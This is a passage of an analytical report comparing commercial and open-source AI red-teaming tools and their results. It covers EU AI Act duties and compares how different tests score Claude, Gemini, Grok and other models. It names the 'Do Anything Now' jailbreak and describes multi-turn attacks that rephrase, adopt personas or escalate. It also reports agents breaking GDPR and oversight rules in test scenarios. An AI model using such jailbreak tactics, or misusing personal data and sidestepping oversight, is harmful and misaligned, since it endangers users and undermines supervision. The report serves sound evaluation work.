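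| Tell people about AI interactions and AI-generated content | Providers and deployers of certain systems | August 2026, with some extensions to December | Whether a chatbot claims to be human |
| Meet the rules for uses such as hiring and credit | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | December 2027 | Some evidence on robustness and security |
| Meet the rules for AI in regulated products | Mainly providers | August 2028 | The same |

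Red teaming has its clearest legal role in the second row. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* explains that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct adversarial testing and document how they did it. This duty covers the developers of the most powerful models. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would not normally have it.

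The bank may still be a provider of the chatbot itself. According to the European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company can be a provider even if another firm developed the system, and wherever the company is based. Which law applies, and when, therefore depends on facts about the customer that a scan of its model can't reveal.

The gap between refusing harmful requests and complying with the law is largest for the high-risk rules. A provider will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. If a hiring model refuses 1,000 discriminatory requests, that is useful evidence about its behavior, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote the documentation or that a recruiter has the time and authority to overrule the model.

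Tests can get closer to the legal question by watching what an agent does when a task invites it to break the law, instead of counting refusals. The Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, did this with ten scenarios based on the GDPR and the AI Act. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scenarios included misuse of personal data and failures of human oversight. *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54% compliance, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10%. Newer models have since replaced both. This kind of test still can't establish whether a company has assigned anyone to supervise the agent.

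A good VirtueRed score also carries no special legal weight, because a vendor's own mapping doesn't create a presumption of compliance. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it meets the matching harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has officially published for that purpose. By October 2026, only one such standard was available, and it covered providers' quality management systems.

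### The case for mapping

Starting from laws and policies can still improve the tests. When Zeng and colleagues compared three leading benchmarks with AIR 2024, the most comprehensive benchmark covered 32 of the 45 broader categories. All three missed automated decision-making, even though the EU, the US and China all address it. Security researchers naturally write tests about malware and weapons, but they may not think of loans and job applications until someone reads the regulations closely.

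Mapping also gives a company's engineers, lawyers and auditors a shared vocabulary. An engineer may describe a problem as "the model guessed a patient's diagnosis", while a lawyer needs to know that it involves health data. If both use the category "Unauthorized inference/synthesis - Health data", they can find the same failures and check whether a fix worked. A dated record of those failures is useful to an auditor even when it lists them under the wrong legal article, because a lawyer can correct the listing.

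## How does it compare with other red-teaming products?

Going by product descriptions, VirtueRed does much the same job as its rivals. No available source reports a head-to-head test that includes it, so it is unknown whether it finds more flaws than they do. VirtueRed hasn't been connected to GreyZone, the benchmark for red-teaming services. Software directories compare only product descriptions. CyberSecTools' *VirtueRed vs Zscaler SPLX Automated AI Red Teaming* is billed as a "head to head", but its conclusion is based on features, integrations and the size of company each product suits. *VirtueRed vs Mindgard Automated AI Red Teaming*, from the same directory, has no user reviews of either product.

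### What the rivals offer

Palo Alto Networks sells a closely similar testing service within its Prisma AIRS platform. The company's *The 3Cs of AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes an attacking agent that profiles the customer's application and then chooses goals to suit it. The company argues that asking for bomb recipes isn't enough to test an agent that reads support emails and handles refunds, because that agent can see customers' personal data. Customers can add their own goals, and developers can set the tests to run after every change as part of their release process. In VirtueRed's usage guide, a person starts each scan by hand.

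Enkrypt AI works more like VirtueRed. According to Enkrypt AI's *What is AI Red Teaming?*, the customer describes the system, chooses risks or compliance frameworks, and picks attack techniques. The platform then writes the prompts, judges the answers and returns a scored report.

Promptfoo requires more work from the user, who defines tests in a configuration file. HackerOne, best known for paying outside hackers to find software bugs, sells testing done by people. It reports individual flaws that it has validated, rather than a failure rate over thousands of prompts.

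Garak and PyRIT are free. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists them, along with Promptfoo, among the most widely adopted tools. Garak sends attacks through modules called probes and checks the answers with detectors. The paper that introduced it, *garak* (2024), argues that security testing should aim more to discover unknown weaknesses than to produce comparable scores. PyRIT uses language models as both attacker and judge. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) notes that users can read the attacker's and judge's instructions, and that PyRIT includes a way to evaluate the judge. This is an advantage over VirtueRed, whose judge has no published error rate.

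The table uses the makers' own descriptions where possible. The entry on PyRIT and agents comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for agentic AI red teaming*.

| Product | Date of description | What it tests | How it handles agents | Method | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtueRed | 2026 | Models and applications | Simulated workplaces, sold under several names | Proprietary | Fortinet |
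| Prisma AIRS | November 2025 | Models, applications and agents | Attacks fitted to the agent's tools and data | Proprietary | Palo Alto Networks |
| Enkrypt AI | August 2026 | Models, agents and the servers that give agents tools | Attacks before launch | Commercial, with public documentation | Anaconda |
| Promptfoo | February 2025 | Models and applications | Checks for actions beyond set limits | Open source | OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026 |
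| HackerOne | 2026 | AI systems, including those that use tools | Findings such as tool abuse and failures of trust between agents | Human testers | HackerOne |
| Garak | 2024 | Language models and chat systems | Checks the replies | Open source | NVIDIA |
| PyRIT | 2024 | Generative AI systems | Imitates roles and permissions through prompts, without modeling real ones | Open source | Microsoft |

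VirtueRed's image and video tests may set it apart from some of these products, but developers can extend PyRIT to models that handle more than text. Anaconda also says Enkrypt AI's tests address manipulated images, altered documents and faked voices.

Several rivals map failures to outside frameworks, as VirtueRed does, but VirtueRed's guide is unusual in putting EU laws first. Palo Alto Networks uses the OWASP and NIST frameworks, and Promptfoo uses OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. HackerOne uses all three and is more careful about what a mapping means. Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* tells HackerOne's customers that the mapping is not certification and doesn't guarantee compliance. It also urges them to prepare for the EU's high-risk rules in August 2026, a date the EU has since postponed.

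### Why the advertised counts don't rank the products

Palo Alto Networks advertises more than 500 "attack vectors". VirtueRed has more than 600, according to CyberSecTools, although Fortinet now claims only "hundreds". Anaconda credits Enkrypt AI with more than 300 "attack categories", and Promptfoo lists more than 50 "vulnerability types". These sources use different units, so the counts don't show that VirtueRed tests twelve times as much as Promptfoo.

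Palo Alto Networks comes closest to explaining what it counts as an attack vector. It describes an attack as a technique combined with an objective, and says its 500 vectors cover more than 50 techniques. A vendor with 50 techniques and 10 objectives could truthfully advertise 50 techniques, 10 objectives or 500 combinations, and adding one objective would create 50 more combinations. No available source explains what Virtue AI counts as a vector.

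Other vendors can split categories as freely as Virtue AI does in its catalog. Promptfoo, for example, has one test for illegal drugs and another for methamphetamine.

The products also differ in type. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design*, a survey of 23 tools, found that five only help a human tester and can't query a target themselves. Among the rest, it distinguishes ready-made benchmarks from harnesses, which are configurable frameworks. A benchmark has a fixed number of prompts, but a harness that writes its own prompts can produce as many as the user will pay for.

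Giskard (2026), which sells a competing tool, wrote in its market guide that buyers can learn "almost nothing" from a feature list about whether a tool will find the vulnerabilities that matter. Giskard is right about this, although it has an interest in discounting other companies' numbers.

.406 Ventures' *Mindgard Raises $30M Series A* (2026) credits Mindgard's technology with finding more than 150 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI products, including some from OpenAI and Google. That is a more useful number to advertise, because outsiders can look up a disclosed vulnerability and judge how serious it is. But Mindgard also employs security experts, so the total doesn't show how much its software finds without them.

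### One model, four verdicts

Different testers can get very different results from the same model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long obsolete, received at least four public assessments within four months of its February 2025 release, with differing results.

The best result came from Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI governance software. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 37 jailbreaks, including "Do Anything Now", a well-known prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its rules. Claude resisted all of them and gave no unsafe answers to 200 other prompts on sensitive topics, according to Lazzaro's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*. People checked the automated verdicts.

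A perfect score on 37 prompts is limited evidence of robustness, because a model that failed 5% of such attacks would still have about a 15% chance of resisting all 37 (0.95³⁷). The prompts were also known exploits, which Anthropic could have trained the model to refuse.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI, used harder attacks. The company asked experienced red teamers to write 500 prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and to revise each one until it got past a model's safeguards. Each prompt came with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, such as whether it named specific chemical ingredients. Three AI judges voted on every question, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.28, the worst of the Anthropic models tested, against 14.09 for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

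The newer model was also much more useful, refusing 3.8% of harmless requests on similar topics, compared with 21.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack success rate alone doesn't show this trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

Holistic AI turned on the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, but Knight and colleagues did not. That could explain part of the gap, though the choice of attacks probably mattered more. In FORTRESS, thinking lowered the risk score of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 27.91 to 19.57, but lowered Claude Opus 4's score only from 28.89 to 26.45.

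The two tests also rank Claude and OpenAI's o1 differently. In Holistic AI's test, o1 matched Claude on the jailbreaks and did slightly worse overall, with five unsafe answers out of 237. In FORTRESS, o1's risk score was 21.69, about half of Claude's. DeepSeek R1 did poorly on both tests. It resisted only 12 of Holistic AI's 37 jailbreaks and had the highest risk score of the 26 models in FORTRESS.

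FORTRESS also has weaknesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both one of the judges and one of the targets. The judges agreed with people 89% of the time, but only after the team reworded unclear questions and discarded the 60 sets with the lowest agreement.

Promptfoo's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025) reports an average pass rate of 79.9% on more than 1,600 probes, with thinking turned off. Its 39 categories range from chemical weapons to impersonation and political bias, so the average mixes serious failures with trivial ones. The three "critical issues" listed on the page are the three tests that Promptfoo labels critical, and Claude passed between 91% and 98% of the probes in each. The sample failure at the end of the page comes from a different model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

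Lakera's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* (2025) gives the model a risk score of 31.54 out of 100, the second best of 14 models. Lakera counts any departure from the assigned task as a failure. If an attacker gets a bank's chatbot to write a haiku about chemistry, Lakera counts the attack as successful, because the same trick might produce something dangerous. FORTRESS would treat the haiku as harmless. Both definitions are reasonable, but a buyer who sees only the scores 31.54 and 40.28 can't tell that they measure different things.

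### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco, which sells a rival product called AI Defense, has published a larger study of how test design affects results. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 models. In the single-turn test, each model received the same 2,006 prompts, one at a time. In the multi-turn test, which totaled 6,986 attacks across all the models, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or escalating gradually. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

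| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Grok without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite look equally weak in the single-turn test, but in the multi-turn test Grok had the highest rate of all 15 models and Nova had the lowest. Turning on Grok's reasoning halved its multi-turn rate, so a scan of one configuration may be a poor guide to another configuration of the same model.

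Nova's result is odd, though, because an attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone shouldn't make attacks less successful. All three Nova models resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test, which suggests that the two tests also used different requests or different ways of making them. Conley and Chang show convincingly that the choice of test can reverse a ranking, but they don't show how much of the change comes from the extra turns.

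The multi-turn rates may also understate the danger because Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeeded. Each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher. But the rates may overstate the danger because Conley and Chang tested bare models without a company's instructions or filters and deliberately included difficult prompts. They don't give an error rate for the verdicts either.

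VirtueRed could in principle run multi-turn attacks, because the function that connects a local model receives the whole conversation. No available source gives the number of turns its attacks use, so a buyer can't compare a VirtueRed score with either column.

### Who owns the testers?

A neutral tester would help settle such disagreements, but larger companies have been buying the specialists. Check Point bought Lakera in 2025, and Zscaler bought SPLX. Fortinet bought Virtue AI, and in August 2026 Anaconda announced that it had acquired Enkrypt AI (Anaconda, 2026). In November CrowdStrike said it would buy Dreadnode, which tests AI systems, and Fiddler, which monitors them (Otto, 2026). Mindgard was still raising venture capital in August 2026.

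The OpenAI deal creates a conflict of interest, because Promptfoo's users test models from many developers and its new owner would be one of them. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, while continuing the open-source project. Promptfoo co-founder Michael D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting other companies' models, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. The open code offers some protection, because outsiders can check whether the tests go easier on OpenAI's models.

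Fortinet has a different conflict of interest. It doesn't compete with the developers whose models VirtueRed tests, but it sells guardrails, which customers have more reason to buy when a test shows a high failure rate. Virtue AI had the same conflict before the sale because it sold VirtueGuard. In an announcement carried by Help Net Security, it also called its agent-testing platform an "independent oversight layer". The platform may be independent of the agent under test, but its seller still has an interest in the results. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco have a similar conflict because they also sell both tests and protection. None of the available sources shows that any of these companies has distorted a result.

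The main argument for a single supplier is speed. A company that finds a new jailbreak can immediately update its own guardrail to block it, without waiting for a customer to pass the details to another vendor. This matters because customers are exposed for as long as a known flaw stays open. Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition* quotes Fortinet's chief executive, Ken Xie, on his vision of "continuous AI assurance". Red Hat gave a similar reason for buying Chatterbox Labs, whose products combine safety testing with guardrails.

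Faster repair is a reason to buy the test and the guardrail from one supplier, but a much weaker reason to let that supplier check the repair. Suppose a chatbot fails 15% of attacks, whoever writes them. The supplier adds a guardrail that blocks 90% of the successful attacks in its own library but only half of those from elsewhere. Its next scan shows a failure rate of 1.5%, while the rate for outside attacks is 7.5%. This can happen without any cheating, because the guardrail and the test share the same blind spots. A customer could keep the faster repair and avoid this problem by having another tester, or someone using a free tool such as Garak, run the second scan.
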